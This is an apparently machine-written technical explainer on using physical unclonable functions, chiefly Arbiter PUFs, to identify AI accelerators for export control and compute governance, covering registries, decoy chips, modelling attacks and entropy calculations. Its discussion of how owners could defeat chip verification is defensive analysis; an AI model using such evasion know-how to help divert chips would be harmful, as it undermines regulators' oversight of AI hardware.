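# Can physical unclonable functions identify AI chips for compute governance?

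## What does compute governance need from a chip's identity?

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or measurement whose output depends on manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce on purpose. Two chips of the same design from the same production line still differ slightly in their wires and transistors, and a PUF turns those differences into bits. In *What Is a PUF and Why Might You Need One?*, the physicist Egan calls the result a "silicon fingerprint" and traces the idea from smart cards to an emerging role in data centres.

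Compute governance regulates AI by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. Many of its rules need a verifier (a regulator, a treaty body or the manufacturer) to tell one chip from every other chip of the same model. The verifier may be in another country, and the chip's owner may want to mislead it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 proposed governance mechanisms and relays a suggestion that PUFs could identify the chips in a registry, with the warning that their security and feasibility need more research.

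### Why regulators want to tell AI chips apart

The chips at issue are AI accelerators, such as data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), built for the heavy computation of training and running AI models. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but hardware is easier to track than any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes hardware as a physical good that only one party can use at a time and that officials can identify, count and track. Ansari adds that large training runs need facilities that draw a lot of power, that governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and that the number of operations gives a rough measure of AI capability. The industry is also small, with fewer than two dozen facilities making chips at the most advanced level as of 2023.

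Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have continued to evade the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is quite uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes that investigators have found. Smuggling is hard to stop partly because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a customer, and each sale is a chance to divert it. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry some mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that legislators are negotiating its inclusion in the annual defence bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a set of chip export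 measures to the same package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The simplest tool on offer is a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which owners report their chips and where they keep them, and update the record at every sale. It rates the idea as feasible in under a year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a version that also covers decommissioning, so that owners cannot simply write chips off. Each entry describes one chip, and an inspector has to match the object in the rack to the entry. If a copied identifier passes for the original, an owner can show the inspector 10,000 matching objects and run the 10,000 real chips somewhere else. (No identifier solves every problem with registries. An owner could also combine registered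 chips with older ones that nobody ever registered.)

A location check has the same dependency. In the version that most proposals favour, servers in known places time a chip's response. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides such schemes into positioning and a cryptographic proof of identity. Without proof of identity, the timing shows only that some device within a certain radius replied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) relies on existing chips to supply that proof through attestation, in which a device sends a remote party evidence of what it is or what state it is in.

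Licensing goes further by letting a regulator restrict a chip remotely. In the schemes Ansari describes, a chip holds a signed certificate that an authority renews periodically. If the certificate lapses, the chip slows down or stops; one proposal would cut it to 1% of its normal performance. The authority would refuse to renew the certificate of a chip found in the wrong country. But if it cannot tell which chip is requesting renewal, the owner of a diverted chip can use the identity of a chip that never moved.

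### The decoy problem

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an evasion in which an owner moves the registered chip and leaves a decoy in its place to respond to the verifier. The timing looks right because the decoy is in the approved data centre, and the registry looks right too. Identity is so important here because the only thing wrong is that the device replying is not the one in the record.

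US prosecutors allege that smugglers have already done a low-technology version of this. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment in March 2026, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants arranged for large numbers of them to go on to China. To pass the manufacturer's audit, they allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies. The defendants are presumed innocent.

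Those replicas did not work, so any test that made each server compute something would have exposed them. A remote check must handle a harder case, in which a working device is connected to a real network and its owner has studied the check.

To cope with this, an identifier has to be unique, so that one record matches one chip. It has to be hard to remove, because an owner who strips it off makes a registered chip anonymous. It has to be hard to forge, or decoys will pass as registered chips. The verifier should also be able to read it remotely, because visits are expensive. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found none in which physical inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal-timing checks did. Cameras are cheaper than visits, but Avellar notes that an owner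 can stage the footage or generate it with AI.

A chip identifier that can be read remotely is harder to protect against forgery. If the identifier is a fixed number, every reading reveals what a forger needs.

### Serial numbers and secret keys

Manufacturers already tag AI chips with fixed, unique numbers, and *Asterisk* magazine proposed building a registry on these numbers because they are relatively hard to remove. The most durable kind is the electronic chip ID, or ECID, which the factory burns into one-time fuses in the silicon during wafer test, before packaging the die. nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that an ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, which makes it unique. An inspector can read it with an inexpensive adapter on the circuit board's test pins, without opening the package.

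Changing an ECID is hard. A blown fuse cannot be restored, so an attacker with electrical access could spoil the number by blowing more fuses but could not set it to a chosen value. To do that, the attacker would have to remove the die from its packaging and use a focused ion beam, and a laboratory can look for signs of repackaging afterwards. The post also proposes a use for ECIDs that needs no remote reading. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates the most advanced AI chips, could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of IDs, after which nobody could delete a chip from the production record without detection. The author infers, reasonably, that TSMC keeps such a list. A regulator could then compare the number of chips it has found with the number that exist.

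So an ECID identifies a chip but does not prove that the chip is present. The fuses stop an owner from rewriting the number inside the genuine chip, but anyone who has seen the number once can make a different device send it. A plain number is enough for mobile networks to check for stolen phones. Every phone has a unique equipment number, which the network compares with a list of stolen handsets when the phone registers, as IAPS describes. A thief gains nothing by sending a number on that list, whereas a smuggler running a decoy wants to send a number that the verifier expects.

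Secret keys deal with this by making every reply different. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip, and the verifier records the matching public key. To check the chip, the verifier sends a new random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the verifier tests the signature against the public key. An eavesdropper learns only the signature for a number that the verifier will not use again. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 GPU already works roughly this way, using a fused key, which the manufacturer writes permanently into the chip.

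The weakness of a key is that it is data and can be copied. If an owner extracts it from the chip, a decoy with a copy will produce valid signatures for as long as the verifier trusts that key. IAPS therefore lists the key's confidentiality as an assumption of the whole scheme. That assumption is hard to meet when the adversary owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

### How a PUF check works

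A PUF identifies a chip by its manufacturing differences, without anyone writing an identity into it. The verifier sends the chip an input, called the challenge, and the chip returns an output, called the response, which depends on both the challenge and those differences. A challenge and a chip's response to it form a challenge-response pair. Another chip of the same design may well give a different response to the same challenge.

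Engineers classify PUFs by how many challenges they accept. A weak PUF accepts few. Its responses stay inside the chip, which uses them to make a secret key, so to a verifier the chip behaves like any other chip with a key. A strong PUF accepts so many challenges that nobody can read out all the responses, and a verifier can use the challenge-response pairs directly. With 64-bit challenges, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and reading a billion per second would take about 585 years. "Strong" and "weak" refer only to the number of challenges, and a strong PUF can be quite insecure. To avoid confusion, the international standard for PUFs uses "extensive" and "confined" instead.

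The best-known strong PUF is the Arbiter PUF, which sends two signals through a chain of switches and records which arrives first as its response bit. Tee and Happel try to get a similar effect from existing GPU hardware, without a special circuit. They measure the order in which parts of a GPU reach a shared counter, and use this as a fingerprint to tell one GPU from another. The protocol for using the fingerprint is much the same as for a PUF.

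Identification begins with enrolment, the trusted first measurement, before the chip goes on sale. The verifier runs a large set of randomly chosen challenges on the chip and stores the challenge-response pairs under the chip's registry entry. The verifier must be sure it is measuring the genuine chip, and must then keep the pairs secret, because anyone with a copy can impersonate the chip until the pairs run out.

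Months later the verifier wants to check the chip. It takes some unused challenges from the table, sends them, and compares what comes back with what it stored. PUFs are physical measurements and so a little noisy, which means that the verifier has to accept a few mismatches. Here is a toy check with eight challenges and one-bit responses, in which the verifier tolerates one error:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mismatches |
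|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored at enrolment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Genuine chip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Decoy that guesses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The genuine chip passes despite one noisy bit, and the decoy fails. The verifier then crosses out all eight pairs. Tee and Happel explain that if the verifier ever repeated a challenge, an owner could save the first response, move the chip, and have another machine send the saved copy. An owner who could predict new challenges could also collect the responses in advance, so the verifier must choose challenges at random from a set too large for the owner to try them all. Because each pair can be used only once, a verifier that stores 10,000 pairs and uses 64 in each weekly check will run out in about three years.

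### Why the bits have to be independent

A decoy without access to the chip could still pass by guessing every response bit correctly. Suppose that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 across manufactured chips, and that the bits are independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. The decoy then guesses each bit correctly with probability 1/2, and all k of them with probability 2⁻ᵏ. This is about one in a million for 20 bits and about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits.

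Tolerating noise gives some of this away. If the verifier accepts up to t mismatches, every string within t errors of the right one also passes, and the decoy's chance rises to

[C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,t)] × 2⁻ᵏ,

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. In the toy check this comes to (1 + 8)/256, or 3.5%, which is far too high. With 64 bits and six permitted errors it is about one in 220 billion. The allowance for noise costs a lot, but a verifier can make up for it by asking for more bits.

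Dependence between bits is more damaging. If two challenges give the same response on every chip, an observer who has seen one response knows the other, so the second bit adds nothing and the chance of guessing both is 1/2 rather than 1/4. Partial dependence also makes guessing easier, but by less. Response similarity measures this dependence as the probability, across manufactured chips, that two given challenges produce the same response. It is 1/2 for independent fair bits, and the further it is from 1/2 in either direction, the more one response reveals about the other.

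Small leaks also add up over a whole check. If an observer has seen enough old pairs to predict each new bit with probability 0.9, given the bits before it, the chance of getting all 64 right is 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850. Min-entropy measures, in bits, how hard a value is to guess in one try. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the best guesser's chance of success. A 64-bit response has 64 bits of min-entropy if its bits are independent fair coin flips, but fewer than 10 if they are as predictable as in this example.

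"Unclonable" means that nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same differences. This doesn't stop a decoy, which needs only the right bits, and software could supply those. In a modelling attack, someone fits a model to the pairs they have observed and uses it to predict responses they have not seen. The case for a strong PUF as a chip's identity therefore depends on whether its response bits are independent, or close enough to it, for an observer who has watched earlier checks. There is reason to doubt this, because a strong PUF produces its enormous number of responses from a small number of physical parts, which every response reuses.

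## How does an Arbiter PUF tell one chip from another?

In an Arbiter PUF, two signals race through a chain of switches, and a small circuit at the end, called the arbiter, records which signal arrives first. Every response reuses the same switches.

### The race, step by step

The chain has n stages, often 64, and the challenge has one bit for each. Two signals enter each stage, one on an upper path and one on a lower path. If the stage's challenge bit is 0, the signals stay on their paths. If it is 1, they swap paths. The chip sets all the stages, starts both signals and waits for the arbiter. Lim, in *Extracting Secret Keys from Integrated Circuits* (2004), measured 50 nanoseconds for one race through 64 stages.

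Engineers lay out the two paths as symmetrically as they can, so that only manufacturing differences determine which signal arrives first. Changing the challenge sends the signals through different segments, which can change the winner. The same challenge selects the same segments on another chip, but their delays are different, so the winner can differ there too.

Here is a toy version with three stages. Call the upper signal's delay minus the lower signal's delay the gap. A straight stage adds its own small difference to the gap. A crossed stage first reverses the gap's sign, because the signal that was behind on the upper path is now behind on the lower one, and then adds a different small difference. The table follows the challenge 010 on two chips, with invented delays in picoseconds:

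| Stage | Setting | Chip A adds | Chip A's gap | Chip B adds | Chip B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | straight | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| 2 | crossed | +4 | −3 + 4 = +1 | +1 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| 3 | straight | +1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

The upper signal arrives 2 picoseconds after the lower one on chip A and 1 picosecond before it on chip B, so the two chips return different bits.

A single bit is not enough to identify a chip, so a verifier needs the results of many races. In *Design and Implementation of PUF-Based "Unclonable" RFID ICs*, Devadas, Suh and colleagues (2008) put the circuit into radio tags for goods. Their tag expands one 64-bit challenge into a series of challenges and runs the same circuit on each to produce a response of 64 bits or more. A chip could also carry several copies of the circuit and run them at once.

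### Where the design came from

Gassend, Clarke and colleagues at MIT introduced the idea of a silicon PUF in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002). Earlier circuits had used manufacturing differences to give each chip a single fixed number. The MIT team proposed using these differences to produce many challenge-response pairs instead, and tested this on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic a user can reconfigure after manufacture. They made a delay circuit oscillate by feeding its output back into its input, then counted the oscillations rather than using an arbiter. Because heat and supply voltage change the count, they used the ratio of the counts from two such circuits.

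One of their delay circuits was already a chain of switches. They recognized that its paths share most of their delays, and that the variation available to the circuit grows only in proportion to its size. They wrote that if the delays simply add up, an adversary could calculate them from a number of measurements proportional to the number of stages. To make the delays interact in a more complicated way, they added components. This makes the dependence between paths harder to exploit but doesn't remove it.

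*A technique to build a secret key in integrated circuits* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2004) describes a custom chip built on the same principle, and Lim's thesis of that year analyses the arbiter design in detail. Racing two signals is much faster than counting oscillations. It is also less sensitive to heat, which slows both paths together and usually leaves the order of arrival unchanged. However, each measurement yields only one bit, while a precise delay would yield several.

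### Why 2ⁿ challenges draw on n + 1 numbers

The standard model of the circuit assumes that delays add up, as they do in the toy example. Dumoulin, Rao and Devroye (2024), in *On the Response Entropy of APUFs*, write it as

R = sign(φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φₙ₊₁wₙ₊₁).

Here R is the response, written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The weights w depend only on the chip's delays, and the signs φ depend only on the challenge. The sign φᵢ is +1 if the challenge has an even number of 1s from position i to the end, and −1 if it has an odd number. The last sign, φₙ₊₁, is always +1. The rule works because each crossing reverses the sign of any delay difference that arose earlier in the chain, so two crossings cancel out.

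Chip A in the example has six stage differences, three in the table and three for the settings that challenge 010 didn't use. If the unused ones are −1, −2 and −5, the six combine into four weights: 2, −2, 4 and −2. Challenge 010 multiplies these weights by −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the sum is −2 + 2 + 4 − 2 = 2, the same gap as in the table. The other seven challenges use the same four weights with different signs.

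A 64-stage circuit has 256 segment delays, which combine into 65 weights. Dumoulin and colleagues show that the weights are independent if the delays vary independently and follow the same bell curve. All 1.8 × 10¹⁹ responses then come from 65 independent numbers. Each extra stage doubles the number of challenges but adds only one weight. In *An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016), Spenke, Breithaupt and Plaga allow one byte per stage and estimate that even a design combining ten Arbiter PUFs of 128 stages holds only about 1.3 kilobytes of information. By the same estimate, a single 64-stage circuit holds 64 bytes, about as much as a line of text.

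An Arbiter PUF's responses are predictable because they all depend on the same weights. Each response an observer sees narrows down those weights, and modelling attacks use this to predict the other responses. Some responses can be guessed from others even without fitting a model. If two challenges differ only in the first bit, their sums differ only in the sign of the w₁ term, and the responses will usually match. If they differ only in the last bit, every term except the final one changes sign, and the responses will usually be opposite.

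The model fits real circuits well in practice, though they could in principle depart from it because neighbouring wires affect each other and delays need not add exactly. Lim estimated the model's parameters in repeated experiments on fabricated chips and found no need for a non-linear correction. Spenke and colleagues fitted a linear model to their FPGA circuit that mispredicted only about 1.4% of responses to random challenges.

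### Uniqueness, bias and reliability

Engineers usually judge a PUF by three measures. Uniqueness is the share of response bits that differ between two chips given the same challenges, averaged over many pairs of chips, and is ideally 50%. Bias is a departure from equal numbers of 0s and 1s. It can affect one chip across many challenges or one challenge across many chips. The second kind is worse for identification because a bit that is 1 on nearly every chip hardly helps tell them apart. Reliability is the share of bits that match the enrolled ones when the verifier repeats a challenge, and is ideally 100%.

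Lim measured all of these on 37 test chips made with a 0.18-micrometre process. At first only about 10% of the responses were 1s, because the arbiter was a latch, a simple memory circuit, that returned a 1 only if one particular signal arrived early enough. Near-ties therefore came out as 0. Lim corrected this bias by fixing 12 of the 64 challenge bits at values that offset it. The responses then split roughly evenly between 0s and 1s, but the number of usable challenges fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁵².

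Two chips differed on average in 23% of their responses, and the most similar pair differed in 17%. The layout was not perfectly symmetrical, and every chip had the same asymmetry. Lim estimated that the part of the delay difference between the two paths that was common to all chips was about 1.75 times as large as the part specific to each chip. Of 10,000 challenges, nearly a fifth produced the same response on all 37 chips. A verifier can still tell such chips apart, but it needs more response bits.

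*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) points out that a PUF can score well on these measures and still be easy to predict. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each chip holds one random bit. The chip's response to any challenge is a publicly known, evenly balanced function of the challenge, inverted if the bit is 1. Average uniqueness is then 50%, there is no bias and reliability is perfect, but anyone who has seen one challenge-response pair from a chip can predict all its other responses.

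### Why the verifier has to tolerate wrong bits

When two signals reach the arbiter almost together, electrical noise can decide the outcome, so the same challenge may return 0 now and 1 a moment later. Temperature and supply voltage can also change the outcome, because they don't slow every segment by the same amount. In Lim's chips, about 0.7% of bits changed between repeated measurements under constant conditions. Warming a chip from 27 °C to 70 °C raised this to 4.8%, and a 2% change in supply voltage raised it to 3.7%.

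The verifier sets a threshold between the number of wrong bits it expects from the genuine chip and the number it expects from a different one. Lim calculated that a check with 443 challenges that allows up to 48 wrong bits would make a mistake less than once in a billion times. The genuine chip, at its noisiest, would return about 21 wrong bits, and a different chip about 97. This calculation covers only other chips of the same design. Software that predicted each bit with 90% accuracy would return about 44 wrong bits on average and would usually pass.

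A check this long also uses up the verifier's table faster. With a weekly check of 443 bits, the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example would last about five months instead of three years.

Devadas and colleagues, who worked for a company selling PUFs, reported a wider margin for their radio tags. The 128-bit responses of different tags differed by about 64 bits, and repeated measurements of one tag differed by about 12 to 16 bits. With a threshold of around 32 differing bits, they estimated the chance of accepting a wrong tag or rejecting a genuine one at a few in a billion or less. Their circuit scrambled its output to resist modelling, so these figures don't describe the plain Arbiter PUF.

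Ageing is harder to assess. Wires and transistors degrade with use, so a chip's responses could drift from those recorded at enrolment. Lim saw no clear change over 25 days of normal operation, but recommended further tests at high temperatures and unstable voltages. An AI accelerator may run hot for years, so a 25-day test is weak evidence that its responses would stay the same.

### The 2012 study of custom chips

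*PUFs* (Katzenbeisser, Kocabaş and colleagues, 2012) reported a much larger test. The team built five kinds of PUF into the same chip to compare them fairly, and measured 96 copies made by TSMC with 65-nanometre features. Each chip held 256 Arbiter PUFs of 64 stages, or 24,576 in all. The team tested each Arbiter PUF with 13,000 challenges, at temperatures from −40 °C to +85 °C and at supply voltages up to 10% above and below normal. They also ran encryption on a processor core next to the PUFs to imitate a working chip.

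The Arbiter PUFs were robust, with an error rate below 10% in every test. Temperature hardly affected the error rate, but the working core raised it significantly, mostly in the circuits closest to the core.

Their unpredictability was much worse. The team compressed each PUF's responses with a general-purpose algorithm, on the principle that truly random bits cannot be compressed. At room temperature and normal voltage, the results were:

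| Type of PUF | Challenges available | Size after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 2⁶⁴ | 51% |
| Ring oscillator | 32,640 | 77% |
| Flip-flop | 256 | 87% |
| Latch | 256 | 70% |
| SRAM | 2,048 | 100% |

Ring oscillator PUFs compare the speeds of two oscillating circuits, and the last three types read the values that memory cells settle into at power-up. The SRAM type's responses did not compress at all, but it has so few challenges that an adversary with access could copy its whole table of challenges and responses. The Arbiter PUF has by far the most challenges, and its responses compressed the most. Compression gives only an upper limit on entropy, because a compression algorithm can miss patterns that a better one would find.

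Katzenbeisser and colleagues also estimated how uncertain the response to a challenge remains for someone who knows the responses to every challenge that differs from it in one bit. They found the remaining entropy "remarkably low" and attributed this to the circuit's linear structure. The test is demanding because a verifier choosing 64-bit challenges at random would almost never send two that differ in only one bit. The 13,000 challenges consisted of 200 random ones and the 64 one-bit neighbours of each, so the compression result also appears to describe a set full of closely related challenges. The study is strong evidence that the dependence implied by the linear model exists in manufactured chips, but it does not show how quickly randomly chosen challenge-response pairs make other responses predictable.

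### Bias on FPGAs

Researchers often test Arbiter PUFs on FPGAs because they can try a new circuit without manufacturing a chip. The results tend to be worse than on custom silicon. An FPGA connects its components through a ready-made network of switches, so a designer cannot draw two matching wires. Spenke and colleagues report that the imbalance at the two ends of the chain is always at least ten times as large as the manufacturing differences. Every FPGA with the same configuration has the same imbalance, so the same signal tends to arrive first on all of them. *A New Mode of Operation for Arbiter PUF to Improve Uniqueness*, by Machida, Yamamoto and colleagues, cites earlier work in which Arbiter PUFs on one FPGA model gave almost identical responses on different chips.

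Spenke and colleagues worked around this by keeping only challenges that ended in a near-tie on a reference chip. For those challenges, the wiring imbalance nearly cancels out, so manufacturing differences can decide the race on other chips.

Milder bias also makes responses easier to guess. *A Theoretical Framework for the Analysis of Physical Unclonable Function Interfaces* (Van Dijk and Jin, 2023) cites an FPGA implementation in which the bias of individual Arbiter PUFs ranged from 50.2% to 61.6%. At the top of that range, a forger who always guesses the more common value is right 61.6% of the time. Even if the bits were otherwise independent, a 64-bit response would have only about 45 bits of min-entropy. That is still hard to guess, so bias of this size is a smaller problem than dependence between responses.

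A manufacturer adding an Arbiter PUF to an AI accelerator would design its own wiring and could avoid most of the FPGA's imbalance. The custom-chip results are therefore a better guide than the FPGA results, although those chips were made with much older processes than today's accelerators.

### Recent measurements

Newer work has not filled that gap. Two recent papers on Arbiter PUFs rely on simulation. *Arbiter PUF* (2025) models a version built with memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) reports a simulated error rate of 1.8% when temperature and voltage vary.

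Two other papers measure real chips but study memory instead of races. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) compares 14 boards each of two microcontroller models. Both models became less reliable as they warmed up, and at 50 °C one was almost twice as noisy as the other. A PUF's error rate on one chip model may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on another. *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf memory chips gave less repeatable responses when their temperature differed from the one at which the researchers enrolled them, and it recommends enrolling each chip at several temperatures. Gassend and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2002 for very large temperature changes.

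None of these four papers is about AI accelerators. For accelerators, the most worrying of the older results may be the errors that the 2012 study found near the working core. An Arbiter PUF on an accelerator would sit beside far more switching circuitry, so the verifier might have to allow more wrong bits or ask the owner to pause the chip's work during a check.

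## How much do one or two known pairs reveal about another response?

All of an Arbiter PUF's responses depend on the same few weights, so each response an observer sees reveals something about the others. Dumoulin and colleagues calculated how well an observer who knows one or two challenge-response pairs can guess the response to another challenge. The accuracy depends heavily on how the challenges are related. With random challenges on a 64-stage circuit, an observer who knows one pair guesses right about 53% of the time instead of 50%. With closely related challenges, knowing one pair can raise this to 94%.

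Earlier work had mostly assumed that verifiers use random challenges, and had paid little attention to how exposing one response affects another.

### What the calculation assumes

Dumoulin and colleagues start from the linear model and treat each path segment's delay as an independent draw from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). A curve with its tails cut off would be more realistic, since a real delay can't be negative, but manufacturing variation is small enough that cutting them off would make little difference.

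Under these assumptions, half of all chips return 1 to a given challenge and half return 0, so an observer who knows no pairs has only a 50% chance of guessing a chip's response. Lim's test chips were far from this ideal because they shared an asymmetry. An observer could guess many of their bits correctly without knowing any pairs, so the model makes such chips look more secure than they are.

The model also leaves out noise, so a modeled chip always gives the same response to the same challenge. It doesn't cover abnormal chips in which one stage has an unusually large delay, which could by itself determine the outcome of most races.

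All the probabilities, like response similarity, are taken across manufactured chips. On any particular chip, two responses either match or don't, but the observer can't tell which, so with a response similarity of 0.8, guessing that they match has an 80% chance of being right. To do better, the observer would need to know more than the design and one pair, such as measurements of the chip's delays.

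### The formula for one known pair

For an Arbiter PUF with n stages, the response similarity of two challenges is

1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(2s/n − 1),

where s measures how far the two challenges agree. To find s, the observer converts each challenge into its n + 1 signs, the φs of the linear model, and counts the positions where the signs are the same. The first and last positions count for half each, because their weights combine delays from only one stage, while every other weight combines delays from two neighbouring stages and so varies twice as much. The last sign is always +1, so it always contributes its half. The largest possible value of s is n, when the two challenges are identical.

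The quantity 2s/n − 1 is the correlation between the two gaps, the final delay differences that the two challenges produce. A weight shifts both gaps in the same direction where the signs agree and in opposite directions where they disagree. A fraction s/n of the variation therefore adds to the correlation and the remaining 1 − s/n subtracts from it, which gives 2s/n − 1. The correlation is 1 for identical challenges, 0 for unrelated ones and close to −1 for challenges with nearly opposite signs.

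The arcsine converts this correlation into a probability, which we can show geometrically. If we rescale the weights so that they all vary equally, we can represent each chip as an arrow pointing in a random direction. A challenge cuts the space of directions in half, with chips on one side returning 1 and chips on the other returning 0. A second challenge makes another cut, and the two responses differ only on chips whose arrows fall in the wedges between the cuts. If the cuts are at an angle θ, those wedges contain a fraction θ/π of all chips. The correlation is the cosine of θ, which gives the formula above.

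The formula does not depend on the size of the manufacturing differences. Doubling the variation would widen the gaps, which might make the responses less noisy, but one response would still reveal exactly as much about another.

Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the formula with a five-stage circuit. Suppose that an observer knows the response to 00000, whose signs are all +1:

| Other challenge | Its signs | s | Correlation | Response similarity |
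|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | − + + + + + | 4.5 | 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| 00110 | + + + − + + | 4 | 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| 00001 | − − − − − + | 0.5 | −0.8 | about 0.2 |

For the first two challenges, the observer should guess that the response matches the known one. For 00001, the observer should guess the opposite, and will be right about 80% of the time.

The table also shows that the number of differing bits is a poor guide to how two challenges' responses are related. Challenge 00001 differs from 00000 in only one bit but usually gives the opposite response. Challenge 00110 differs from 00000 in two bits but gives the same response on most chips, because its two crossings cancel out for all the delays that arose before them.

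### Related challenges

On longer circuits, related challenges can be even more predictable. Applied to 64 stages, the formula gives these results for two challenges that differ in a single bit:

| Bit that differs | s | Response similarity | Accuracy of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 63.5 | 0.944 | 94% |
| 16th | 48.5 | 0.672 | 67% |
| 32nd | 32.5 | 0.505 | 50.5% |
| 48th | 16.5 | 0.339 | 66% |
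| 64th | 0.5 | 0.056 | 94% |

A change in the middle of the chain scrambles the race almost perfectly, unlike a change at either end.

This helps to explain why Katzenbeisser and colleagues found so little entropy left in a response when an observer knew the responses to all 64 challenges that differ from its own by one bit. According to the formula, the response to the challenge that differs in the first bit would alone let the observer guess correctly 94% of the time. Even if noise flipped 4.8% of responses, as happened when Lim warmed a chip to 70 °C, the guess would still be right about 90% of the time or more.

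Engineers had for years tested for this kind of weakness by changing up to t bits of a challenge and measuring how often the response changes, which should ideally be half the time. In *Security Analysis of Arbiter PUF and Its Lightweight Compositions Under Predictability Test*, Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues (2017) argue that two standard tests of this type, the Hamming distance test and the propagation criterion test, are not enough to establish that a design is unpredictable. They propose a version of the Hamming distance test that also accounts for which bits changed.

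In the 64-stage table, a one-bit change reverses the response exactly half the time when averaged over all 64 positions, because the positions near the start of the chain balance those near the end. A test that pooled the positions would therefore give the Arbiter PUF a perfect score, even though an observer can predict the effect of changing the first or last bit with 94% accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues analysed the Arbiter PUF and two designs that combine several of them, the XOR PUF and the Lightweight Secure PUF, and checked their theory on simulated and FPGA circuits. They also describe cases in which an adversary can exploit any departure from the ideal value of one half. For the plain Arbiter PUF, Dumoulin and colleagues give a formula that covers any two challenges. They say the earlier analysis covers changes to one bit or two consecutive bits and uses integrals that have no closed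 form. The bit-flip tests are still useful because an engineer can run them on a real chip, including one whose delays don't follow the model.

A verifier should therefore avoid any regular pattern of challenges. Suppose it counted in binary through the first 10,000 challenges for a 64-stage circuit, with the last bit changing fastest. These challenges all share their first 50 bits, so for any two of them, most of the signs either all agree or all disagree. An observer who knew one response could then guess any of the other 9,999 with at least 69% accuracy. Responses to consecutive challenges can be much easier to predict from each other. For example, challenges 0 and 1 differ only in the last bit, so their responses are opposite on 94% of chips.

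### Random challenges

Each challenge has its own combination of signs, so choosing a challenge at random also chooses all its signs at random, except the last. About half of the signs will match those of any known challenge. With 64 stages, the number of matching signs, s, is typically within about four of 32. At s = 36, the response similarity is 0.54, which is of little use to a forger.

One known pair makes the responses to some other challenges highly predictable, but a verifier choosing at random would almost never pick one of those challenges. By the formula, one known pair on a 64-stage circuit lets an observer predict the responses to 192 of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ other challenges with at least 90% accuracy. If the verifier stores 10,000 random challenges at enrolment, the chance that any two of them are this closely related is about one in two billion.

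Dumoulin and colleagues average over all the possible challenges to find how well an observer would do against a random one. They express the result as the accuracy of the best guess and as two kinds of entropy, measured in bits:

| After one known pair | 32 stages | 64 stages | 128 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.5465 | 0.5323 | 0.5226 |
| Min-entropy | 0.8747 | 0.9112 | 0.9369 |
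| Shannon entropy | 0.9900 | 0.9952 | 0.9977 |

With 64 stages, the observer's guess is about three percentage points more accurate than a coin flip. In a 64-bit check, a decoy using one old pair would get about 34 bits right on average instead of 32, but it would need 58 to pass if the verifier tolerates six errors. One exposed pair therefore barely helps a forger, provided that the verifier chose its challenges at random.

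A longer chain leaks less per pair, but each doubling of the number of stages cuts the observer's advantage by only about 30%, so halving the advantage takes roughly four times as many stages. This is because the share of signs that agree, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, typically deviates from one half by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the number of signs.

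### Why min-entropy falls faster than Shannon entropy

In the table, a response has exactly one bit of both min-entropy and Shannon entropy before the observer knows any pairs. Once the observer knows one pair from a 64-stage circuit, the response has lost about 9% of its min-entropy but only about 0.5% of its Shannon entropy. A designer who quoted the Shannon figure would make the leak look almost twenty times smaller.

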